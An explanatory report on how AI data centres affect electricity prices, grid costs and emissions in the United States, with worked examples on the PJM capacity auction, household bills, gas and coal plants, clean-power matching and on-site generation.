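Even at the capped price, PJM bought 6,831 MW less than it needed to meet its reliability target, after a shortfall of 6,517 MW the year before. It is planning an emergency purchase to help fill the gap. PJM says it may still be able to serve all its customers in 2028/29, but with thinner reserves and more risk. New plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied only 525 MW, down from 774 MW in the previous auction, while the forecast peak rose by 1,375 MW.

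### The market monitor's estimate

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates what caused a price by rerunning the auction with one thing changed. Its *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025), for example, tested the effect of the agreed maximum and minimum prices. To estimate the effect of data centres, the company removes their load from the forecast and compares the resulting total with the actual one.

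The company's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that, by this method, data centres added $29.4 billion to the four auctions from 2025/26 to 2028/29, or 46% of the $63.6 billion total. Their share fell from 63% in the first of these auctions to 38% in the last. The cap probably explains much of that decline, because it holds down the actual total and so narrows the gap between it and the total in the rerun without data centres.

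Most of the added cost comes from data centres that had not been built when PJM made its forecasts. In the 2027/28 auction they accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion. Over the first three auctions, forecast data centres added $21.3 billion, according to Utility Dive, which leaves about $1.8 billion for existing ones. Bowring's figure for 2028/29 includes both existing and forecast data centres.

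This split depends on the order in which the monitor removes the load. Suppose an auction needs 102 GW, including 1 GW for existing data centres and 1 GW for forecast ones. The price is $250 at 102 GW, $100 at 101 GW and $50 at 100 GW. Removing the first gigawatt saves $5.6 billion, and removing the second saves $1.9 billion. The monitor removes the forecast load first, so forecast data centres get the larger figure.

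That order makes sense for deciding whether to plan for more data centres, since the existing ones are already connected. The split shows how much customers are paying because of a forecast. They owe plant owners for the capacity PJM bought even if some of the expected data centres never open. But the $1.8 billion doesn't mean that an existing data centre raises the price less than a new one of the same size.

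### Other reasons the price rose

Coal plants offered 3,541 MW less capacity in the latest auction than in the one before, mainly because of planned closures. This drop is more than twice the increase in forecast peak demand. Gas offers rose by 5,550 MW, partly because some plants switched to gas, so some of the missing coal capacity is still on the grid.

PJM also changed how it accredits capacity. In the 2024/25 auction, each megawatt of generating capacity offered counted for an average of 0.96 MW. In the next auction, when the price jumped, it counted for 0.79 MW. PJM measured its requirement on the new basis too, so the change didn't create an 18% shortage. The two results are harder to compare, though, because the change altered which plants counted for most and Dominion's territory in Virginia joined the auction in the same year. The latest revision raised accreditation, which was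 one of the main reasons the supply offered increased in 2028/29.

PJM's target reserve margin also rose, from 17.7% in 2024/25 to 20% in 2028/29. PJM sets the target at the level it calculates will limit shortages to one day in ten years. With a forecast peak of about 166 GW, the increase requires another 3.8 GW of installed capacity. This accounts for a little over 40% of PJM's shortfall, which was 8.7 GW when measured in installed rather than accredited capacity.

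High prices should attract new plants, but developers have had little time to respond. PJM held the latest auction about 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more. According to Reuters, a gas turbine ordered after the auction would take about six years to arrive, a year longer than Spencer and Singh estimated. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes that year's shortfall to data centre growth combined with "global supply chain friction". *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report from New Jersey, says investors are also wary because they don't know how many data centres will come or how PJM will change the market's rules.

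None of this refutes the monitor's estimate that customers would have saved $29.4 billion if the data centre load had been absent and nothing else had changed. Because supply was tight, any one of several changes could have prevented most of the price rise. A rerun that included the closed coal plants would also show savings of billions of dollars, and the separate estimates could add up to more than the whole increase. In the longer run, the saving from removing the data centre load would have been smaller, because lower prices would have led more old plants to close.

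The rise also looks larger when measured from 2024/25, when the price of $28.92 was the lowest of the 11 auctions since 2018/19. The latest price is 11 times the 2024/25 price but only about twice the 2018/19 price of $164.77.

### From the auction to the bill

The $16.4 billion is the number of megawatts bought multiplied by the price. Customers as a group pay less than that because many utilities own power plants or have long contracts with them. For example, a utility might need 1,000 MW of capacity and own 900 MW. At $325, it pays $118.6 million into the auction as a buyer and receives $106.7 million as a seller. If its regulator passes the income on to customers, they pay the difference of $11.9 million, plus the regulated cost of the plants.

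A household in a state that has separated generation from local delivery has much less protection, because its supplier has to buy capacity at the market price or sign a contract that reflects it. If that household is responsible for 3 kW of capacity, the 2028/29 price works out as:

0.003 MW × $325 × 365 days = $356 a year, or about $30 a month.

At the 2024/25 price, the same 3 kW would have cost $2.60 a month. The monitor attributes 38% of the latest auction's cost to data centres, which would be about $11 of the $30. Households won't start paying the 2028/29 price until June 2028, and those with fixed-price contracts may start later.

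The monitor also calculated that data centre load added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to wholesale costs through the capacity market from January to July 2026, according to Utility Dive. A household that uses 900 kWh a month would pay about $9.40 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount.

The total wholesale cost of power in PJM was $116.53 per megawatt-hour over those seven months, up from $79.57 a year earlier. Even if all of the monitor's $10.48 were new, it would account for only 28% of the increase. Energy costs also rose sharply, and data centres may have contributed to that, but the $10.48 covers only capacity.

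### Energy prices and power lines

Extra demand raises energy prices in much the same way as it raises capacity prices, but hour by hour. It can therefore raise prices in Texas too, even though Texas has no capacity market.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models the effect of data centre growth on household electricity costs in Texas, using 2023 weather. In the model, this growth adds 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $15 a month for a household that uses 900 kWh. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the other 32%. Making data centres pay for every new power line would therefore leave most of the increase in place.

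Household bills still depend on how transmission costs are shared. Texas divides these costs according to customers' demand when the whole system peaks. If the model leaves data centres out of that calculation, the household's extra cost rises from 1.64 to 1.87 cents, even though nothing more is built. A data centre that cuts its use in those hours would help the grid, but it could also shift part of the cost of the lines to other customers.

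Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied both channels in *Nature Energy* in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) describes their work, based on Cornell's announcement and a CBS News report. The researchers looked at roughly 4,000 data centres, some already built and others only planned, and at electricity demand and infrastructure projects on four large US grids between 2020 and 2025. They estimate that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth, and 15% in Virginia. They found no clear change in New York, which has fewer data centres.

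Annual investment in transmission on the four grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34 billion in 2025. Feng and You link $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025 to data centre growth. Data centres paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, and residents paid most of the remaining $5.13 billion. Lower-income rural households paid a disproportionate share, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026).

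You's explanation is that the costs are divided according to past consumption. Suppose a utility builds a line costing $100 million a year for a new 1 GW data centre, and its other customers have a combined peak of 9 GW. If it divides the cost by last year's peak demand, the data centre pays nothing in its first year. After that, it pays only $10 million a year, because its share of the total peak is 10%. The other customers who help to pay may also live far from the data centre. Feng and You report that residents of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help to pay for grid upgrades linked to growth in Virginia.

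The California result is the most doubtful. Wholesale modelling by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which Bot Mutiny also describes, finds little effect in most of the state. The two results may be compatible, because a local shortage of transmission could raise prices in the southern Bay Area with little effect elsewhere in California. The Dallas Fed modelling is closer to the Virginia result, with its middle scenarios putting the effect there above 10%.

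A 15% or 20% rise in wholesale prices raises household bills by a smaller percentage, because bills also cover local wires and other costs. If wholesale energy makes up 40% of a bill, a 20% rise in wholesale prices adds 8% to the bill. State regulators decide how much of a utility's costs each group of customers pays, and the groups argue over their shares. The University of Florida notes in an article on the process that large data centres can afford to hire experts in cost allocation.

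### When data centres lower prices

Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle compared US states and found that growth in electricity demand was associated with lower average retail prices. In October 2025, *The Economist* added data centres to Berkeley Lab's model and found no link between new data centres and the rise in bills from 2019 to 2024, according to a passage quoted on the Hacker News forum. Bills in Virginia, which gained the most data centres, rose less than the model projected.

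*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) finds that data centres modestly reduced average US electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that each doubling of data centre capacity lowered the average retail price by 3.5%. Data centres lowered prices by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more sales.

That result calls for caution for two reasons. Developers prefer places where they expect power to stay cheap, so low prices could attract data centres rather than result from them. The researchers recognise this and aim to estimate a causal effect, not just a correlation. The average price across all customers can also fall just because a large new customer pays a low rate, even if no household saves anything. The study finds economies of scale within customer classes as well as across them, so this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

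Other customers gain when a data centre pays more than the costs it adds. Suppose a utility's customers pay $1.3 billion a year. A new data centre would use 1 TWh and pay 8 cents per kWh, or $80 million. Generating its electricity costs $50 million, and any new plants and lines cost $60 million a year:

| | Data centre pays | Cost it adds | Other customers' bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare plants and lines | $80 million | $50 million | down 2.3% |
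| New plants and lines needed | $80 million | $110 million | up 2.3% |
| New plants and lines built, but data centre never opens | nothing | $60 million | up 4.6% |

Brattle's range for a large new customer is wider. Roberts (2026), who interviewed two of the report's authors, writes in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* that such a customer could lower other customers' rates by as much as 6% or raise them by as much as 9%. Regulators control most of the factors that determine the outcome, including the rate the data centre pays.

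Asa Watten of EPRI, a co-author of the study that found lower prices, also expects bills to rise in the last case in the table. He told Fortune that data centres could increase prices "in a way that they did not do in the past" if the grid adds capacity for them and they don't come.

The same argument applies in Britain, where electricity use has fallen by 16% since 2000. In *Build the grid (and make data centres pay for it)*, Dumitriu (2026) argues that data centres could lower the price per unit by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. A commentary from the London School of Economics (LSE) argues that extra demand instead raises the price, because it makes the grid rely more on expensive plants built for peak hours. Dumitriu's argument is weaker where the network has little room, as in west London, where new homes were already waiting for capacity.

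### What it adds to a household's bill

The studies that find lower prices end in 2024, when PJM still had capacity to spare. Its customers began paying $269.92 per megawatt-day for capacity in June 2025, so those studies could not have detected the effect of the expensive auctions. Virginia's electricity rates rose about as fast as the national average up to 2024, but Fortune reported in July 2026 that residential prices there had risen by more than 13% in a year. Data centres may not have caused all of that increase.

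The type of market matters as much as the period. When a regulated utility runs out of spare capacity, its customers pay for the new plant. In a market like PJM's, customers also pay existing plants a higher price. National averages combine both systems, and places with and without large data centres.

Several other studies find small increases. A Harvard and University of Pennsylvania working paper finds that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40 at the utilities studied, according to Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026). Industrial prices may have risen more because wholesale power makes up a larger share of a factory's bill than of a household's, which includes more for local wires. An MIT working paper estimates that data centres raised US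 residential rates by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

A University of Southern California study described by Bot Mutiny finds that doubling a utility's data centre capacity is associated with a 0.62% rise in residential prices. The association appears mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, and isn't statistically significant at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of US customers.

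At the July 2026 average price of 18.31 cents per kWh, a household using 900 kWh a month pays about $165. The estimates would change its bill by these amounts:

| Estimate | What it covers | Published figure | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas model | Texas, wholesale and transmission | 1.64 cents per kWh | +$14.80 |
| PJM's market monitor | PJM in early 2026, capacity only | $10.48 per MWh | +$9.40 |
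| MIT | United States | 2.1% | +$3.40 |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania | Selected utilities, 2020–2025 | $1.70 per MWh | +$1.50 |
| USC | Each doubling of a utility's data centre capacity | 0.62% | about +$1 |
| Watten and co-authors | Each doubling, 2015–2024, all customers | −3.5% | −$5.80 |

The last row assumes that households share equally in the fall in average prices. The two largest figures come from methods that calculate data centres' effect on wholesale costs and assume that it is passed on to customers. The smaller figures come mostly from prices that utilities actually charged. Those prices take longer to respond, and the data cover many places with spare capacity.

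Even the larger figures leave much of the recent increase in US bills unexplained. *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*, a review of the research, also attributes the increase to spending on stronger grids, disaster recovery, volatile fuel prices and regulation, in proportions that vary by region. In California, average prices rose by nearly 40% over a few years, largely because of wildfire costs.

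## Gas, coal and emissions on the grid

When a new data centre starts drawing power, a plant somewhere on the grid has to produce more. That plant usually burns gas or coal, because nuclear, wind and solar plants rarely have output to spare. Their extra output costs almost nothing to produce, so grid operators already take nearly all of it.

How much carbon dioxide (CO2) such a plant emits depends on its fuel and on its efficiency, the share of the fuel's heat that it turns into electricity:

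emissions per MWh of electricity = emissions per MWh of heat / efficiency

Burning gas releases about 0.18 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour of heat, and burning coal about 0.33. A combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine as well, has an efficiency of around 50%. It therefore emits 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity. A typical coal plant, at 33%, emits about 1 tonne. A 1 GW data centre with a load factor of 80% uses 7 TWh a year, which gives:

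| Supply | Tonnes of CO2 per MWh | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 0.36 | 2.5 |
| Simple gas turbine (33% efficient) | 0.55 | 3.9 |
| Coal plant | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| US average mix, 2023 | 0.37 | 2.6 |
| World average mix | 0.49 | 3.4 |

The world average is the IEA's figure for annual emissions from electricity generation, 13,900 million tonnes, divided by consumption of 28,600 TWh. None of these figures includes the methane that leaks from gas wells, pipelines and coal mines.

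The average US emissions rate is close to that of a new gas plant only because it blends coal with nuclear, wind and solar. It doesn't measure marginal emissions, the CO2 that extra demand adds. Suppose the new data centre's extra power comes from gas plants in 70% of hours, coal plants in 20%, and wind or solar farms that would otherwise have wasted it in 10%. The marginal rate is then 0.70 × 0.36 + 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.45 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the data centre would add 3.2 million tonnes a year, over a fifth more than the average rate would give.

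Over several years, the data centre's effect on emissions depends on which power plants are built or kept open because of its demand. If it leads to new wind and solar farms that cover 60% of its use, with gas covering the rest, it adds about 1 million tonnes a year. If it keeps a coal plant running that would otherwise have closed, it could add 7 million tonnes a year.

### New gas plants

Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and manufacturers cannot keep up. Jaffe (2026) reports that Siemens Energy has a backlog of 69 GW, Mitsubishi has 35 GW of large turbines on order, and GE Vernova has a backlog of 116 GW, with new turbines due for delivery in 2031. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in its latest quarter and signed contracts for 20 GW. At that shipping rate, it would need almost ten years to clear its backlog, so delivery in 2031 depends on a large increase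 in production.

Some of that backlog may never turn into power plants. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) notes that the 116 GW includes slot reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule for buyers who have not yet placed a firm order. Manufacturers are still expanding, despite their losses after the United States overbuilt gas plants around 2000. Utility Dive reports that Siemens Energy expects to deliver 15 to 16 GW of turbines this year. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that the company now expects the world to install 110 to 120 GW a year, up from its earlier estimate of 90 to 100 GW.

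The shortage has made gas power more expensive. The financial advisory firm Lazard estimates each technology's levelised cost, the average cost per unit of electricity over a plant's life. For a new US combined-cycle plant the average rose from $78 per megawatt-hour in 2025 to $90 in 2026, according to Gas Outlook (2026). Lazard describes gas costs as the highest in 15 years and adds that recent quotes for new plants are higher still. Utility Dive gives the ranges without subsidies:

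| New US plant | Levelised cost per MWh |
|---|---|
| Onshore wind | $37–99 |
| Large solar farm | $40–98 |
| Combined-cycle gas | $51–129 |
| Gas for peak hours | $144–276 |
| Nuclear | $175–255 |

The cost figures that show solar and wind as cheaper than gas leave out the cost of supplying power on a still night. Price also matters less to a data centre developer than to most customers. A combined-cycle plant costs about $2,000 per kilowatt to build, while an AI data centre, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Paying twice the usual price for a power plant therefore adds only about 5% to the cost of the project, which the developer may recover by opening a year earlier.

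Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit group that tracks power plants, found that US gas capacity in development nearly tripled in 2025 to 252 GW (Martos, 2026, *Betting big on data centers*). By August 2026 it had reached 378 GW, a third of the world total, as Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double in six months*, reports:

| | All US gas projects | Built mainly to serve data centres |
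|---|---|---|
| In development, including under construction | 378 GW | 189 GW |
| Under construction | 52 GW | 16.9 GW |

Half of the 378 GW of planned US gas capacity is for data centres. Of that half, 9% is under construction, compared with 19% of the rest. More than half of the data centre projects have not named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines. Human Progress cites Michael Thomas, founder of the market research firm Cleanview, as saying that about 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically started operating. At that rate, 113 GW would open, increasing existing US gas capacity by about a fifth.

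Even that may be too high, because the past rate comes from years when turbines were easier to buy. Rives and Dlin (2026) also report that planning for new US fossil-fuel plants slowed in the second quarter of 2026, after two years of double-digit growth every quarter. The 50% rise that Global Energy Monitor reports covers the first half of the year, so much of it may have come in the first three months.

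The 189 GW consists of plants dedicated to data centres, many of them on site. Nearly half would use engines or simple-cycle turbines, which emit more CO2 per unit of electricity than combined-cycle plants. The figure leaves out plants that utilities build for the grid to meet expected demand from data centres. Duke Energy, which serves customers in the Carolinas, Florida and the Midwest, has a $103 billion spending plan that focuses heavily on new gas plants. Its list of prospective large loads has stayed at about 15.4 GW since early 2026 (Penrod, 2026, *Duke Energy to stay course on data center-fueled growth plan*).

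### Coal plants that stay open

At the start of 2025, US power companies planned to close 8.5 GW of coal plants that year. They closed 2.6 GW, the least since 2010, according to the EIA's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025* (2026). They postponed closing another 4.8 GW and cancelled plans to close the remaining 1.1 GW. Federal emergency orders applied to about 3.2 GW of the units due to close, and the owners of three other plants, totalling 2.2 GW, chose to delay closing them.

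Several utilities have named data centres as a reason for delaying the closure of coal plants. DeSmog's *These 15 Coal Plants Would Have Retired. Then Came AI and Trump* (2025) identified 15 plants whose closures had been delayed since January 2025 and examined their owners' statements. The evidence is clearest for Southern Company, which now plans to run units at two large Georgia plants until as late as 2039 instead of closing them between 2028 and 2035. Its chief executive cited data centres and said the company would extend coal plants "as long as we can". In Mississippi, Southern delayed closing a 500 MW coal unit and appeared to cite a planned 500 MW data centre in its filing.

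Dominion Energy concluded in 2020 that its 877 MW Clover plant in Virginia would be uneconomical in every scenario it considered, and planned to close it by 2025. In 2023 it forecast that data centre demand would nearly quadruple by 2038, and it now expects to keep Clover until at least 2045. In Arizona, the utility APS wants to burn coal until 2038 and expects industry and data centres to raise its peak demand by 3.4% a year, or about 65% over 15 years (Walton, 2026, *APS expects sales to double by 2041, plans extending coal use to 2038*).

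Elsewhere data centres played a smaller part. Colorado regulators let Xcel Energy run its Comanche 2 unit for another year because the larger unit beside it had broken down. S&P Global (2025) reports that the regulators found this cheaper than buying power on the market. By October 2025, the Frontier Group, an environmental think tank, had counted at least 12 coal closures delayed by data centres. Its count relies on utilities' stated reasons, and a utility that wants its regulator to approve spending on an old plant has an incentive to stress future demand. DiGangi (2026) reports that Duke's Indiana subsidiary has requested a $431 million rate increase for coal plants and grid upgrades because it expects large new customers, though it has not signed an agreement with any of them.

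The 15 plants identified by DeSmog emitted more than 68 million tons of CO2 in 2024, about 1.5% of US energy emissions. Delaying their closure adds less than that each year, because other plants would have had to replace their output. If combined-cycle gas plants had replaced all of it, emissions would have fallen to roughly 25 million tons, so the delays would account for the other 43 million.

The Energy Department issues the federal orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it keep a plant available for up to 90 days at a time in an emergency. It first used the section this way in May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close. On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that there had been no real emergency and that the department had exceeded its authority (PBS News, 2026, *Federal court rejects Trump administration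 order keeping Michigan coal plant open*). The department asked the full court to rehear the case and extended the order again in November (Associated Press, 2026, *Defying court order, Trump admin again forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*). It was the seventh order for Campbell, whose owner puts the cost so far at more than $300 million (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*).

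Data centres are part of the political case for these orders. President Trump cited demand from AI when he declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has linked coal to "winning the AI race". In Campbell's case, the U.S. Department of Energy cites the plant's regular use when demand is high and wind and solar output is low. A department spokesperson said that Campbell supplied over 650 MW every day during the winter storms of January 2026 and that the orders had prevented blackouts. The court objected that the states responsible for ensuring enough power could have acted instead.

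Utility Dive found that five coal plants under federal order produced a total of 1.5 TWh in the first quarter of 2026, down 65% from a year earlier. One in Washington state produced nothing. If combined-cycle gas plants would otherwise have supplied the 1.5 TWh, the orders added about 1 million tonnes of CO2 in those three months. The voluntary delays probably raise emissions more, because they last for years and cover plants that run regularly.

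US coal generation rose in 2025, which the IEA attributes to higher gas prices and slower coal plant closures. The EIA expects coal generation to start falling again. In November 2026 it forecast that renewables would meet most of the growth in US power demand in 2027 and that power companies would add more than 26 GW of batteries that year (Walton, 2026, *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by renewables*).

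### Clean power and contracts

Worldwide, renewable generation is growing almost as fast as total electricity demand. The IEA expects demand to rise by a little under 1,100 TWh a year until 2030, with data centres accounting for about 90 TWh of that. It expects renewable output to rise by about 1,000 TWh a year, including over 600 TWh from solar. It also expects coal generation to fall slightly by 2030 and power-sector emissions to level off.

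Data centres are unlikely to reverse the global trend. But their electricity still isn't clean, because without their demand the same wind and solar farms could replace more coal. Gas generation is also expected to grow by 2.6% a year, up from about 1.4% a year over the past five years, and the IEA names rising US demand as one of the two main causes.

Technology companies have helped pay for the growth in clean power. *The Energy and AI Nexus* (Singh, 2026) reports that they are the largest corporate buyers of renewable electricity through power purchase agreements (PPAs), which are long-term contracts to buy the output of a particular plant. A PPA gives the developer of a wind or solar farm a predictable income, which makes it easier to borrow money to build.

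Technology companies have also signed contracts for power that doesn't depend on the weather. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years, so that its owner could reopen it. Google agreed the same year to buy up to 500 MW from small reactors that Kairos Power plans to build by 2035, and it has backed a 115 MW geothermal project in Nevada. Meta signed a 20-year contract in 2025 for the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois. The IEA reports that a data centre operator has also ordered a battery project with four times the energy capacity of the previous largest.

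These deals differ in how much clean power they add. Reopening a closed reactor gives the grid electricity it would not otherwise have had. A contract with a running reactor adds clean power only if the plant would otherwise have closed. If the plant would have stayed open, the contract just transfers another company's claim to clean power to the buyer. Clinton falls between these cases because it is still running, but the state subsidy that kept it open ends in 2027. Small reactors would add new supply, but most of their output will arrive in the 2030s, so data centres that open before then will need other sources of power.

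### Annual and hourly matching

A company can truthfully report that it bought as much clean electricity as it used, even if its data centre runs on gas every night. Suppose the 1 GW campus draws a steady 800 MW, or 19.2 gigawatt-hours a day. Its owner buys the same amount from a solar farm that produces 1,920 MW for ten hours a day and nothing for the other 14:

| | Day (10 hours) | Night (14 hours) | Total |
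|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre's use | 8.0 GWh | 11.2 GWh | 19.2 GWh |
| Solar output | 19.2 GWh | 0 | 19.2 GWh |
| Clean power used in the same hour | 8.0 GWh | 0 | 8.0 GWh |

The purchases match 100% of the data centre's electricity use over a year, but only 42% hour by hour. If gas supplies the data centre's power at night, generating it emits about 1.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

Companies usually report emissions from electricity in two ways. The location-based method applies the local grid's average emissions rate to all the electricity the company uses. The market-based method subtracts clean power the company has bought, and under the current rules the company can count clean power from any hour of the same year. The campus in the example would report zero emissions under the market-based method.

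Whether that zero is misleading depends on what the 11.2 gigawatt-hours of surplus solar power replaces each day. If it replaces power from other gas plants, it avoids as much CO2 as the data centre causes at night, and if it replaces coal power, it avoids almost three times as much. But on a grid that already has more solar power at midday than it can use, the surplus may not avoid any emissions.

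Supporters of annual matching, including Amazon and Meta, argue that companies should buy clean power wherever it displaces the most CO2, even on a distant grid. They also say hourly matching would raise costs, so companies might buy less. Google and Microsoft have pursued hourly goals, arguing that only demand for power at night will pay for the batteries, nuclear plants and geothermal wells that a grid without fossil fuels needs. In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the body whose rules most companies follow, proposed requiring purchases to match use by the hour and to come from a grid that can deliver the power.

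Companies can buy clean power where it cuts the most CO2 or match their electricity use hour by hour. Both approaches have merit, because the purchase that cuts the most CO2 this year may do little to replace gas at night in 2035. Hourly figures are still more informative than annual ones about a particular data centre. Google has matched its annual electricity use with renewable purchases since 2017, but by its own hourly measure only about 66% of its electricity was carbon-free in 2024.

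### Companies' emissions and the world total

Three of the largest hyperscalers were moving away from their targets in 2024:

| | Target | Reported for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Halve emissions from 2019 by 2030 | Up 51% since 2019 |
| Microsoft | Remove more CO2 than it emits by 2030 | Up 23% since 2020 |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | Up 6% in a year, to 68 million tonnes |

The totals aren't directly comparable. Amazon's includes its delivery business, Microsoft's is for its financial year, and Google's target leaves out some of its suppliers' emissions. All three use market-based accounting for electricity, so much of the growth they report comes from making chips, steel and concrete. Google reported that its data centres' energy emissions fell by 12% in 2024 while their electricity use rose by 27%. Clean power purchases explain most of that difference, so the dispute over matching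 affects how these reports should be read. S&P Global says the companies' climate ambitions are under further strain as they sign more gas deals.

The IEA projects that emissions from data centres worldwide will double to around 350 million tonnes a year by 2035. The agency estimates that this would be about 2% of the power sector's emissions; it is 2.5% of the sector's current 13,900 million tonnes. The doubling implies that data centres now emit about 175 million tonnes a year, or 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour on consumption of 485 TWh. That rate is well below the world average, probably because almost half of the consumption is in the United States and less of it is on grids dominated by coal.

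In a higher estimate, Singh says data centres could emit 500 million tonnes in 2035, or 1.5% of all energy emissions. He also estimates that using AI to save energy elsewhere could avoid more CO2 than data centres emit. Those savings depend on other industries adopting the technology, and cheaper services could cancel some of them by increasing use.

Data centres can account for a small share of global emissions and still raise local emissions substantially. A single 1 GW campus that keeps a coal plant open adds 7 million tonnes of CO2 a year, which is 2% of the projected global total for data centres in 2035.

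### Lock-in and the price of gas

A gas turbine ordered in 2026 and delivered in 2031 could still be running in 2071. If the data centre it serves replaces its chips every five years, the turbine would outlast about eight generations of chips.

Gas plants are hard to displace once they exist because their construction has already been paid for. A new combined-cycle plant at $90 per megawatt-hour can't compete with a solar farm at $60. Once the plant is open, however, its owner only has to cover fuel and upkeep. At 50% efficiency, a megawatt-hour of electricity takes 6.8 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas, which costs $27 at $4 per million Btu. A solar farm at $60 therefore can't undercut the existing plant.

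Global Energy Monitor estimates that the US gas projects in development in early 2026 would emit 12.1 billion tonnes of CO2 over their lifetimes if developers built them all, according to e-mc2.gr's *US leads record global surge in gas-fired power driven by AI demands*. Those projects total 252 GW, so the estimate works out to 48 million tonnes per gigawatt. At that rate, the 52 GW now under construction would emit about 2.5 billion tonnes, which is a better guide to the emissions the country has already committed to.

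A gas plant's emissions over 40 years depend partly on how much it runs. Owners could run gas plants less as batteries and renewables get cheaper, and keep them for cold, windless weeks. A new gas plant can also replace a more polluting one. In Utah, a 1,017 MW gas plant opened in 2025 on the site of two coal units that closed the same year. But regulation is less likely to force these changes for now, because the US Environmental Protection Agency has repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from coal and gas plants.

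Building gas plants also exposes customers to changes in the gas price for decades. Each $1 rise in the price per million Btu adds about $48 million a year to the cost of running the 1 GW campus on gas, which is little compared with the $40 billion or more the campus cost to build. The rise may affect other customers more, because gas plants often set the wholesale price for everyone. On a grid that sells 100 TWh a year and where gas always sets the price, it would cost customers a total of $680 million a year.

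In 2026 the war in the Middle East disrupted shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz and drove gas prices in Asia and Europe to their highest since the energy crisis of 2022–23, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Average wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier. Several countries burned more coal in place of gas, and the agency expects the power sector's emissions to rise by about 1% in 2026.

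US wholesale electricity prices stayed broadly stable because the country produces its own gas and its export terminals have limited capacity. American data centres have therefore avoided the shock so far. As companies build more terminals, US gas prices will depend more on what buyers in Europe and Asia are willing to pay, while new gas plants add to demand at home.

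## Power plants built at the data centre

A developer can avoid years of waiting for a grid connection by building a power plant at the data centre. The plant usually burns gas, and its electricity usually costs more than the grid's. Developers pay the difference because AI computing earns far more than its electricity costs.

### What a year's delay costs

Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, estimates that an AI data centre brings in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW in New Jersey:

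$17.4 billion / (5 years × 300 MW) = $11.6 million per MW a year

Spencer and Singh put grid electricity for large industrial customers at as little as $60 per megawatt-hour in some US states. On-site gas power costs $180 to $220 if each turbine is available 85% of the time. At the 70% load factor they assume, a 100 MW site uses 613,200 megawatt-hours a year:

| 100 MW site, one year | |
|---|---|
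| Revenue | $1,160 million |
| Grid electricity at $60 | $37 million |
| On-site electricity at $200 | $123 million |
| Extra cost of on-site electricity | $86 million |

A developer that waited a year for a grid connection would save $86 million but give up $1,160 million of revenue. Its loss would be smaller than the difference, because it could also put off buying chips. Even if profit were only a fifth of revenue, the delay would cost $232 million in profit. A developer that already owned the chips would lose more, because they age in storage.

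The $200 price spreads the cost of the plant over many years. Suppose the grid connection arrives after one year and the plant has no further use. At $2,500 per kilowatt, 150 MW of turbines cost $375 million, and charging all of that to one year makes the power about $360 million more expensive than grid electricity. That is well below the lost revenue but more than the $232 million of lost profit. The decision then depends on whether the developer can resell the turbines or keep them as backup.

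Spencer and Singh warn that building a power plant on site can take as long as getting a grid connection, because of turbine shortages, permitting and a lack of pipeline capacity.

### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and batteries

Only one of the 59 data centre projects that Thomas reviewed plans to use the heavy-duty turbines of a large combined-cycle plant, because the wait for them is so long. The others use smaller equipment. The efficiencies below are typical values, and the delivery times come from particular orders:

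| Equipment | Efficiency | Cost per kW | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbine | about 40% | $2,000–2,500 | Ordered December 2025, first units due 2027 |
| Reciprocating engine | 40–45% | – | 8 to 19 months for a 2 GW order |
| Fuel cell | 50–60% | about $2,900 | Ordered May 2026, due to start by the end of the year |
| Combined-cycle plant | about 50% | about $2,000 | 5 years or more |

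Many of the small turbines are adapted jet engines. GE Vernova says it can install one trailer-mounted model in 14 days. The developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a generator. Crusoe also plans to use engines from old Boeing 747s at another site.

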